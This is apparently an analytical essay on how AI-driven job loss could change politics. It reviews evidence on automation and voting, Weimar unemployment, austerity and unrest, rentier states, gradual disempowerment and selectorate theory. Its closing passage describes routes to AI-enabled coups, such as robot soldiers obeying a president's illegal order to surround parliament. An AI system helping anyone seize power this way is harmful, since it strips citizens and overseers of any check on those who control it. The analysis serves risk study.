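People riot over threshing machines only when they have little to lose and no better way to complain, but most workers who lost their jobs to industrial robots after 1990 had unemployment benefits and could vote.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of how people across Western Europe had voted. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that people with similar skills and backgrounds had held in the same region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They didn't rely on people's current jobs because a welder whose plant automated in 2003 might be driving a van by 2010. A country's own troubles could also have driven both its robot purchases and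 its politics, so the researchers predicted the pace of adoption in each country from the pace in others.

The more exposed people were, the more likely they were to vote for the radical right, meaning nationalist parties such as France's National Front. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, a person at the 75th percentile of exposure (more exposed than three-quarters of the sample) was 3.5 percentage points more likely to support such a party than a person at the 25th percentile. That is a very large difference in proportion to average support in the sample, which was only about 5%. The effect remains after the researchers account for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing social status.

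The effect is small in absolute terms. If 3% of the less exposed group voted for the radical right, 6.5% of the more exposed group did, and the rest voted for someone else or stayed at home. The study's main weakness is that exposure is an estimate. The data don't record who lost a job to a robot, and the measure could pick up other misfortunes of people with the same schooling and kind of work.

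These voters moved to the right even though parties of the left had spent a century promising to protect workers from machines. Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions is part of the reason, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. A union gives displaced workers an explanation of what happened and somebody to blame, and workers without a union may get both from a party. The researchers had not tested this idea when they described it, but it would matter for AI, because most American office workers have never belonged to a union.

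### Robots in the 2016 American election

Frey and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 3,108 American counties. They calculated how much each local labour market's exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015, using the national growth of robots in each industry and the share of local people who worked in that industry. They compared this with how far each county swung towards the Republicans between Mitt Romney's defeat in 2012 and Donald Trump's victory in 2016.

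The preferred estimate is that one more robot per thousand workers moved a county 1.3 percentage points further towards Trump. This adjusts for differences in education, race, age, manufacturing and Chinese imports, and compares counties within the same state. Exposure to robots is predicted from the industries a place had in 1980, so a recent local slump cannot easily explain the result. A county at the 75th percentile had about two-thirds of a robot more per thousand workers than one at the 25th, which implies a difference of about 0.9 points in the vote, compared with an average county swing of almost six points towards the Republicans.

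In their much bolder headline claim, Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had hardly grown in those years. The result depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins in their calculation by one hundredth of a percentage point. When they estimate the effect with the same controls but without predicting exposure from 1980 industries, it shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.5. By the same arithmetic, Trump would then keep Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and the presidency. A second method, which predicts American robot adoption from European adoption, is so imprecise with all the controls included that its results are consistent with no effect. Robots probably moved some votes towards Trump, but the claim that robots decided the election is a guess, because the vote was so close that almost anything that moved votes could have been decisive.

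Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had taken long before, and few voters would have heard this as a promise about machines. So even if Frey and colleagues are right that automation won Trump the election, the voters it swayed were not necessarily asking for fewer robots, and he had no particular reason to do anything about automation.

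### Chinese imports and the missing middle

By far the most detailed study of job losses and American politics is about trade, but losing a job to Chinese competition has much the same result for a worker as losing it to a machine. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made furniture, clothes or toys lost factories quickly.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, followed elections to the House of Representatives from 2002 to 2016 and compared districts by how much Chinese competition their local industries faced. They used only the part of import growth that came from China's rising productivity, since imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything. Again comparing the 75th percentile of exposure with the 25th, they found:

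- Turnout rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the harder-hit districts between 2002 and 2010.
- The chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 points more over the same period.
- The chance of electing a conservative Republican, as opposed to a moderate one, rose by about 13 points more between 2002 and 2016.
- The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about one point more between 2000 and 2016.

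The Republicans' overall share of House votes hardly changed and may have fallen slightly. They seem to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points decide the seat, and lost them in safe ones. A modest change in opinion can therefore greatly change who governs, which lends some support to worries about AI and elections.

Import competition hurt moderates the most. It helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in counties where white voters were a minority. The same kind of factory closure moved people in opposite directions, depending on which politicians they already thought were on their side. Anyone who predicts that AI will move displaced workers to the left, or to the right, has to explain why they would not split this way again.

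Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and many of the individual results only narrowly pass the usual tests for ruling out chance. Their separate estimates for white-majority and other counties are less certain, because each split of the data adds another chance of a false result. Other researchers have found that Democrats gained votes in exposed counties between 2002 and 2010.

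In this study, Chinese imports rose fastest just after 2001 and had done most of their damage by 2008, but they had no visible effect on which party won House seats until 2010. Voters in exposed towns took most of a decade to change their representatives. If AI moved as fast as some developers expect, several more waves of layoffs could happen before voters reacted to the first at the polls.

### Whom the unemployed of Weimar Germany voted for

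Unlike these countries, Germany had mass unemployment on the scale that some AI scenarios describe. By early 1932, about six million Germans were registered as out of work. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Many people conclude that the unemployed put Hitler in power.

Research on unemployment and the Nazi vote has had mixed results. *Climate of Hate*, a study of far-right voting and hate crime in modern Germany, reviews some of it. One early analysis found that unemployed people in 1932 tended towards extreme parties, the Communists as well as the Nazis. Another found a link between unemployment and the Nazi vote in the elections of 1932 and 1933, but none in 1930, when the party made its first large gains.

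King, Rosen, Tanner and Wagner (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, asked which groups had switched. The ballot was secret, so historians have only the totals for each district, which can be misleading. Suppose a town's only mill closes. The mill workers turn to the Communists, while the grocer and the landlord, having lost customers and rent, turn to the Nazis. Unemployment and the Nazi vote both rise, even though no unemployed person voted Nazi. King and colleagues estimated how each group voted with a statistical method that combines the limits set by each district's totals with patterns across many districts.

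On their estimates, the unemployed, and workers at high risk of joining them, turned more often to the Communists. The Nazis gained most from people whom King and colleagues call the working poor: shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and others who worked for themselves or their families. The Depression had hurt these people badly, but they were in little danger of losing a job, and a party that promised to abolish private property had little to offer a man whose only security was a small shop. The result still rests on estimates from district totals and broad occupational groups, and nobody can go back and ask the voters. (Frey's and Autor's studies have a version of the same problem. They show that exposed places changed, which leaves open whether the displaced workers or their neighbours did the changing.)

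The government's response to the slump also seems to have mattered. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree while unemployment was rising. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner, McKee and Stuckler, 2021) compares about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Places that suffered more from the cuts and tax rises voted more heavily for the Nazis, by a few percentage points. The pattern also held between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. An effect of a few points is too small to explain the party's rise from 3% to 37% of the vote, and districts that lost more public money may have differed in other ways.

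The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. Brüning's measures cut officials' pay and taxed people who were still earning, so they hurt many voters who had never been unemployed. The Nazis' support came in large part from people who were afraid of ending up like the unemployed. There would be many such people in an AI slump. For every accountant who lost her job, there might be two who kept theirs on lower pay and a café owner who lost customers when the office upstairs emptied.

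Within months of taking office in January 1933, Hitler's government had banned the Communist Party, broken up the unions and imprisoned many of their members. The Communist Party, which many of the unemployed had voted for, was the first party it destroyed.

### Resignation at Marienthal

The people discussed so far all took some action, even if it was only to vote, but *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes people who mostly took none. Marienthal was an Austrian village built around a single textile mill, which closed as the Depression began. By the time researchers arrived from Vienna in the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of the families had nobody in work and lived on small unemployment payments, which had already run out for some.

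The team collected meal records and diaries, visited homes, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. They found that most families were resigned, though they had thought hardship might make the villagers more radical. These families kept their homes clean and their children fed as well as they could, but they had stopped making plans. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although the books were free and the men had more time to read. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' newspaper fell even further.

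Families' moods closely tracked their income. Families the researchers called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, while those they called apathetic had 19. As the payments shrank, people seem to have become more apathetic, and there is no sign in the study that they turned to revolt at any point.

The Marienthal study covered one village during one winter and did not compare it with a similar village where people still had jobs. Marienthal's workers also had no employer left to strike against. Elsewhere in Austria the calm did not last. In February 1934, Social Democratic workers fought the army in Vienna and several other towns. They lost, and the government banned their party.

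The European robot data show a trace of the same resignation. In an earlier version of that study, Anelli and colleagues reported that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less likely to believe they could influence politics. People who feel that way can still vote for a radical party, perhaps because they see no other way to protest. But the American evidence suggests less resignation, since turnout rose in the districts that lost factories. Apathy is probably common among the long-term unemployed and much less common among their neighbours.

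### Spending cuts and unrest

Whether displaced workers riot may depend on how governments treat them after they lose their jobs. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, compared changes in government budgets with the number of riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008. A typical country had fewer than one and a half such events in years when spending rose, and more than three in years when the government cut spending by 5% of GDP or more. Tax rises had little effect.

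Governments usually cut spending when the economy is already in trouble, so the slump, rather than the cuts, might be causing the unrest. Ponticelli and Voth tested this using budget cuts that governments had made for other reasons, mainly to reduce their debts, and still found a link between cuts and unrest. However, the counts of unrest are crude because they come from newspaper reports, give large and small riots equal weight, and do not show whether the protesters were unemployed miners or students angry about fees.

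Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it becomes to have a welfare system that lets society take the gains without some people losing too much. Colantone, who co-wrote the European robot study, gives a reason to think governments could afford this. Firms that install robots tend to be successful, so governments can tax them, whereas Chinese competition ruined whole industrial districts.

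Income support probably reduces unrest, but it does not always prevent it. England in 1830 had one of the earliest welfare systems in the world, yet labourers who were entitled to poor relief still rioted. The system was under strain by then, and they disliked the way officials ran it enough to throw some of those officials out of the parish. The budget evidence is also about taking away something that people already have. A state that started paying an income to everyone displaced by AI would reduce unrest somewhat, but it would then be in danger whenever it tried to cut the payments, for as long as protest could still hurt it.

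### Local losses and general ones

Of the four outcomes, a change in how people vote has the strongest evidence, at least in democracies. Studies of robots in Europe, robots in America and Chinese imports all find it, with different data and different weaknesses. The change tends to be small and slow, and its direction is hard to predict, but it can still decide close elections. The Swing riots are the best evidence that machines can cause violence, but the rioters had no vote and had just lost a large part of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth say such unrest has been rare so far. Repression seems to have reliably followed where workers attacked property and the state had soldiers to spare. Resignation is the least studied of the four, perhaps because people who stay at home leave few records.

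How far these findings apply to AI depends partly on how widely AI destroys jobs. Nearly all of these studies measure only the political difference between places that lost a lot of work and places that lost less. If AI removed a fifth of the office jobs in every American county in the same year, the method that Frey and colleagues used would find no effect, even if every county had swung by twenty points. Their estimate of 0.9 points therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a nationwide loss of jobs, which could be far larger.

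Rapid AI automation would also lack some of the things that kept past job losses peaceful. A thresher who lived near a manufacturing town could look for work there, but an accountant whose whole profession is shrinking has no similar place to go. According to Caprettini and Voth, threshing machines wiped out a season's income for the largest group of workers in most counties and created no new skilled jobs, while more recent technologies displaced small groups, such as telephone operators, and often increased demand for skilled workers. If AI learns new tasks as fast as employers invent them, its effects would be more like those of the threshing machine than those of the later technologies.

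Widespread job losses could also make anger harder to organise. Autor and colleagues think Chinese imports mattered so much politically because the damage was concentrated in particular towns, where everyone could see what had happened and to whom. Losses spread thinly across every suburb would be harder to see. An analyst who works from home and loses her job may not learn for months that half her neighbours have lost theirs.

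The Swing riots reached 45 counties, but 86% of parishes had none, so the government could send soldiers from quiet areas to the troubled ones. If job losses were everywhere, a government would have fewer quiet areas to draw on, and more of its soldiers would have relatives among the people they faced.

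## The view that citizens would lose their hold on the state

Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but this protects the crowd only as long as the army needs soldiers. Some writers on AI therefore worry less about riots than about citizens becoming irrelevant to the state. Riots end, and a government that still needs its people usually has to make some kind of peace with them afterwards. These writers fear that a government that gets its money, work and protection from machines would have no particular reason to think about its citizens at all.

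On this view, people's leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers helped them win schools, courts and votes. AI could end the state's need for each of these groups without anyone seizing power. There is a fair amount of evidence that rulers granted people rights because they needed them, but much less evidence that rulers take rights back when the need ends.

### Why democracies arose and why they lasted

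Von Knebel's literature review, *Tearing at the Seams?*, goes through the state's needs one at a time. He gathered explanations of democracy from political science, economics and security studies, grouped them, and asked what forecasts about AI would mean for each. He did not test these explanations with new data, so his conclusions are only as good as the studies he reviewed. He concentrated on countries where the rulers themselves led the change, and left out revolutions.

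Democracy tends to go with economic growth, and von Knebel thinks this is partly because growth makes wealth easier to move. A mill owner who can move his money abroad has less to fear from poor voters, because he can do so if they raise his taxes too far. A family whose wealth is an oilfield can't move it, so it has more reason to keep those voters out of power. Von Knebel expects AI to bring growth, but he worries that the wealth will go to whoever controls computing power and data. It isn't obvious which kind of owner an AI company resembles, because its data centres have to stay near their power supply but its software can quickly be moved to another country.

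On security, von Knebel found little support for the idea that armed citizens restrain their governments. Countries with many guns aren't noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and they still needed NATO's aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the idea reply that an uprising doesn't have to win, as long as it is hard to put down. Von Knebel concludes that fear of their own people probably wasn't what drove rulers to democracy. That conclusion seems hasty, because he had set revolutions aside at the start, and gun ownership is a poor measure of how frightened ministers were in 1832. He also cites research that explains reform in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as an attempt to head off unrest.

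He puts more weight on foreign enemies, because rulers needed soldiers and money to fight them. Drones could replace many soldiers. The need for money might preserve some of citizens' influence for longer, if the money still comes from taxes on their pay.

The need for educated workers is harder to predict. AI companies still depend on scarce talent, and Chinese chip firms recruit engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. But a country could urgently need ten thousand such engineers and still have no use for its other educated workers.

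In the rest of the review, von Knebel argues that democracies lasted because they outperformed their rivals. One cited study found that income per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. Democracies also have a good record in war, possibly because they choose their wars more carefully. And they handled information better than the Soviet Union, whose planners could not keep track of an entire economy from Moscow. Von Knebel thinks this last advantage is the one AI is most likely to remove, because a central government could use AI to process far more information than any ministry can today. That may be true, but Soviet planners also had to work with figures that factory managers had made up, which a faster computer would not have fixed.

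Performance matters to the argument because a ruler's reasons for granting the vote don't explain why people keep it. A government that extended the vote to recruit soldiers could have tried to take it back after the war. If von Knebel is right, the vote survived partly because it improved the state's performance, and AI could end that benefit. Another study he cites suggests that there would be little time to respond. Only about one in five democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid breaking down, and economic development does not seem to help at that stage.

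### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the process by which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and the state. They point out that citizens restrain a state in ways that have little to do with voting. Suppose a minister tells the tax office to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. One inspector refuses, another calls a journalist, and a third loses the file. They can resist because the minister needs them to collect taxes. If software runs the audits, the minister faces no such resistance, even though no law has changed and everyone can still vote.

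Kulveit and colleagues describe similar losses elsewhere in the state. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to develop its citizens' skills. A government with automated police no longer has to worry that human officers will refuse to fire on their own relatives. If AI systems draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, citizens may need an AI system to find out what their rights are.

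A democracy could take each of these steps for good reasons. Rival countries may have automated already. AI would probably cost less than clerks, and it wouldn't take bribes or build its own faction. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, crime falls, public services improve, elections take place on time, and the winners ask an AI system which laws to pass. In the worse one, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a risk to manage. The milder future might be harder to resist, since no single event would give people an obvious reason to protest.

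In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more on money. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds a school partly because the pupils will pay more tax when they grow up. Once AI brings in the revenue, the government loses that incentive, and Drago and Laine call this loss the intelligence curse. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than their neighbours. They expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to train people for what comes afterwards, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

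The two works disagree about who would end up with power. Drago and Laine expect it to go to governments and the owners of AI, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even ministers and owners could lose control to systems they no longer understand. Both works reason mainly from incentives, which can take a long time to change a government. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. These cases are evidence that needing skilled people leads to rights, but also that an autocrat can need them for decades without giving them a vote.

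### Soldiers and the vote

History offers more evidence about soldiers than about the other needs. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army in the field lived largely off nearby farms, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Railways removed that limit. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of trains in a campaign, great powers at war fielded about two million more men on average than before. The share of the population under arms more than doubled, rising by about two percentage points.

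After about 1970, that share fell back to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues think it fell because missiles could now hit distant targets accurately, which made huge armies less useful. They are less sure of this result because great powers have fought few wars since then. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army.

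Von Knebel notes that most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Railways and missiles may explain how large armies were, but they don't explain who got the vote. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) treats suffrage as a solution to the commitment problem, because the vote made a ruler's promises to soldiers credible. The paper's mathematical model shows that such a bargain would make sense for both sides, but not how often it was made. Wars also bring down governments, so some of these laws may have had more to do with defeat than with gratitude. German women, for example, got the vote in 1918, after the Kaiser's government had collapsed.

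Many conscripts got no vote. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in China. Japan did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. Russians got a weak parliament only after the revolution of 1905, and Chinese citizens have never been able to vote the Communist Party out.

Rulers who need soldiers probably have to offer them something in return, though not necessarily the vote. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes the abstract of a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that governments with mass armies provided more public services, took less for themselves and worked to give people a shared national identity.

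As mass armies declined, Britain ended conscription by 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither took away anyone's vote as a result, and many more countries became democracies over the next thirty years. If the vote had depended on military service alone, it should have weakened by now, since states need fewer soldiers.

The economic side of the bargain may have fared worse. Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a smaller share of income for the very rich. Both trends reversed in Britain and the United States from around 1980. This is only suggestive, because much else changed in those years, and both governments still needed the young men they no longer conscripted as workers and taxpayers.

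### What oil states show

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work, which makes it the closest existing model for a state that lives on income from AI. The best-known evidence that oil is bad for democracy is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for differences such as income. He suggested three reasons, all of which could also apply to AI. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, so people demand less of them. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil makes a country rich without the schooling and factory and office jobs that usually help people to organise.

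Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, that such comparisons don't separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and is less democratic, but the two were already very different before either produced oil. They instead followed the same countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in some tests countries became slightly more democratic.

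Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect of oil on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments took over the fields and collected the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil held back democracy after this change but not before it. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few decades in which the Cold War also ended and many countries without oil became democracies.

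If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI would depend on who collects the profits. A state that taxed AI heavily, or owned it, would resemble an oil government after the takeovers. If it let the companies keep nearly all the profits, it would be more like an oil government before the takeovers. Its rulers would still need their citizens' taxes, but would also have to deal with some very powerful companies.

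Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They report that taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average wealthy country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They argue that the intelligence curse has begun when other states' revenue starts to look like that of these three countries. But Norway and Congo have almost the same share and very different governments, so the share alone is a poor guide to how a government treats people.

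Some papers on AI have also exaggerated how badly oil states treat their citizens. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. It is closer to the truth about Venezuela since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, although oil had earlier made it one of the richest countries in Latin America. Drago and Laine are more careful, but their main example of poverty is Congo, which has suffered decades of conflict. They mention its $24 trillion in minerals, but these are untapped and so bring in no revenue.

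Drago and Laine take a much more informative comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor while the president's circle kept the money.

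Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So Oman is evidence against the claim that a state with its own income leaves its people in poverty, but it also supports the idea that people need leverage. Drago and Laine doubt this could be repeated with AI. A government far better at detecting and defeating threats would have less to fear, and a ruler who buys people off after a revolt can stop paying once the danger has passed.

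Norway and the Gulf monarchies both share their oil wealth widely with citizens, but only Norwegians can dismiss their government. The main reason is probably the order of events. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil, with honest officials and an active press, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. The Gulf's ruling families were already in power when the oil money arrived, and they used it to stay in power. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

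This is somewhat reassuring for people in democracies, whose countries would already be democratic when AI wealth arrived, as Norway was when it found oil, but not for people in autocracies. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that share their wealth, as the Gulf states do, could be the most stable of all, because their citizens would have less to complain about.

### A small public budget

An invented country can show which incentives would change. Its government taxes wages at 40%, citizens' spending at 20% and company profits at 25%. It spends €65 billion a year on schools, hospitals, police and other services, and gives the rest of the revenue to citizens as pensions and other payments. AI then takes over most paid work, and the economy grows by almost two-thirds.

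| € billion a year | Before AI | After AI, same tax rates | After AI, profit tax at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 150 | 25 | 25 |
| Company profits | 60 | 320 | 320 |
| Tax on wages | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax on citizens' spending | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 15 | 80 | 160 |
| **Total revenue** | **100** | **100** | **200** |
| Public services | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Payments to citizens | 35 | 35 | 135 |
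| What citizens have to spend | 125 | 50 | 150 |

With the same tax rates, the government's total revenue doesn't change, but its reasons for spending the money do. Suppose it is considering colleges that cost €1 billion a year. Before AI, the colleges raise wages by €3 billion, and the wage tax on that is €1.2 billion, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would approve them. After AI, few employers are hiring, so the colleges raise wages by only €0.3 billion and bring in €0.12 billion in tax. If spending the €1 billion on power lines for data centres instead raises profits by €5 billion, the government gets back €1.25 billion in tax.

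Strikes would also lose most of their force. Before AI, a month-long general strike would have cost the government €5 billion in wage tax and much of its profit tax. After AI, it would cost less than €1 billion in wage tax, and the machines would keep working. The companies would gain leverage. If four of them earned nearly all the profits, each would pay close to a fifth of the state's revenue, and the minister would take a threat to leave very seriously. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where customers use it, because multinational companies already avoid tax by recording profits in low-tax countries.

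The government could not regain its old position by raising the tax on wages. Irwin and colleagues give a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP: s / (1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as the tax goes up. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from about 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60% to less than 10% when it is 10%.

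But the government is no poorer than before, has the same legal right to set taxes, and has a larger economy to tax. At the old rates, citizens lose more than half of what they had to spend, but if the government doubles the profit tax, they have more to spend than before. The example assumes that companies don't move abroad or invest less when the rate doubles, and it leaves out what their owners spend. In a country with honest elections, a party that promised to double the tax would expect to win.

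### Whether the vote would be enough

Critics of the disempowerment view can therefore say that voters don't need economic leverage over AI companies, because voters control the tax office and the police who enforce its demands. Most pensioners, for example, do no paid work and none will be called up to fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend enormous sums on them and are nervous about cutting any of it. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which seems to be enough to protect that spending.

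The owners of AI may also be weaker than they look. A shareholder's claim to a data centre has value because courts and police will enforce it. As long as voters control the state and the state controls the army, the owners depend on the voters' consent. AI could even give voters more control over the government. Software that reliably follows the law would not lose a file to protect a friend or block a reform that voters chose. Human officials can do both, in the same way that they can obstruct a corrupt minister.

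The usual reply is that a right is secure only while violating it would harm the government. Suppose the government with the 50% profit tax declares an emergency and postpones the election by a year, while the monthly payments continue. A government that tried this today might face civil servants who refused to carry out the order, a general strike, and an army that stayed in its barracks. If AI does the work of all these people, the government can ignore their objections. The example of pensioners is therefore less reassuring, because the state that pays them still depends on their working children.

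Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could weaken citizens by making them depend on the government for income, instead of the government depending on them for taxes. With the 50% profit tax in the example, 90% of citizens' spending money comes from the state, which could stop paying anyone who caused trouble.

Kuwait shows that material comfort does little to protect citizens' political power. Its citizens pay no income tax, and for decades they had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years and met no serious resistance. However, he already held most of the power, and earlier emirs had suspended parliament too, so Kuwait is a poor guide to what an elected government would do.

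The reply also shows only that a government could get away with breaking the rules, which doesn't mean that it would try. Politicians in established democracies often obey rules that they could probably break, out of habit or belief, or because their rivals in the party would use the scandal against them. Those motives don't depend on who does the country's work. But they have to hold in every government from then on, whereas a government that wanted to end elections would need to succeed only once. (It might also do so deliberately and quickly, with no gradual decline beforehand.)

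Norway is the best evidence that the vote would be enough for citizens to keep their hold on the state, but the evidence is partial. About 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, courts and army. Britain and the United States stopped needing mass armies but still needed workers and taxpayers. Every democracy so far has needed its people as taxpayers, workers, officials or soldiers.

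## The view that rulers equipped with AI would keep power

Even dictators have always needed a winning coalition of helpers to guard the palace, read the opposition's letters and collect taxes. On the view that rulers with AI would keep power, a ruler whose machines did this work would have little reason to step down, because he would be taking a serious personal risk to please people who could no longer hurt him.

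### What a ruler pays for loyalty

The best-known account of how rulers keep their helpers is selectorate theory. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) assume that leaders mainly want to stay in office, and work out how such leaders would spend the state's money. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of joining the winning coalition, the group whose support keeps the leader in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in choosing his successor. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to the top, so the leadership could easily replace anyone who became disloyal.

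Suppose a ruler has revenue of €1,000 million a year. He can hand it out to his supporters or spend it on clinics and roads worth €300 to each of the country's ten million people. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can pay each of them €10 million, and they will not ask for clinics. If he needs 100,000, each gets €10,000, which is still far more than €300. But if he needs five million voters, each would get only €200, so the clinics and roads would please them more for the same money.

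Supporters also have to think about what would happen if they changed sides. Say the ruler picked his 100 from a ruling party of 100,000, and a challenger would pick a new 100 from the same party more or less at random. A general who helped the challenger would have one chance in a thousand of getting €10 million, so changing sides is worth about €10,000 a year to him on average. The ruler could pay all 100 of them €2 million each, keep the other €800 million, and still be making much the better offer. (A real challenger would promise the general a place, but the general could not hold him to it afterwards.)

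By this logic, a ruler who could design his own state would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. He would let everyone vote, to keep the pool of possible replacements large, but rig the count so that he needed the support of only a few people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium he depended on elected governments, and he backed public works, laws to protect women and children, and votes for all men. (Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 during a general strike, so he may not deserve much credit for that.) In the Congo, which he owned personally, he depended on a private army with about 400 European officers. He used slave labour to extract ivory and rubber, and as many as ten million people may have died.

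Autocrats do tend to last longer. A quarter of them stay in office for more than eight years, and almost no democratic leaders do. The theory also implies that governing badly helps an autocrat survive, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among leaders with small coalitions, the longest-lasting tenth stayed for at least 19 years where black markets thrived, compared with at least 13.5 years where the leader delivered peace and fast growth. But the typical leader lasted slightly longer by governing well.

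Other political scientists have doubts about the theory. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistics in its full-length version are biased because the method leaves out a relevant variable. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the idea of a winning coalition is in countries where formal rules do not settle who takes over. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They agree that a dictator's essential supporters are central, but they put less weight on the number of supporters than on whose interests those supporters represent and whether they can restrain him. For example, ten generals with their own troops can restrain a ruler in a way that ten relatives who depend on him for money probably cannot.

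If anything, this last criticism makes the worry about AI more serious. AI could free a ruler from depending on his coalition without making the coalition look smaller. A general whose drones take orders directly from the ruler still has his title, salary and place in the ruling circle, but he can no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out.

### When machines do the supporters' work

Suppose the ruler with €1,000 million has been paying each of his 100 supporters the full €10 million. He needs them because one commands the tanks around the capital, another runs the telephone taps, a third pays the police, and so on. He then spends €200 million a year on AI systems that do the work of 80 of them and their subordinates. The remaining 20 supporters cost another €200 million, leaving him €600 million. The 80 he replaced no longer have tanks or telephone taps to offer a challenger.

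An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do the work that once needed many human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to one in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Most of their argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is today. They assume it could outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

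AI could be openly loyal to whoever holds an office. For example, a country might replace many of its soldiers with robots during a tense stand-off with a rival. The president is commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable for the robots to obey him, but they must also obey the law. In the rush, nobody settles what they should do when his orders are illegal. Nobody has planned a coup yet. But if the president later orders the robots to surround parliament, they may obey, whereas human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders. Designers could try to build robots that refuse too, but the robots would then have to decide when the president was wrong about the law, and officers may be reluctant to trust them with that decision.

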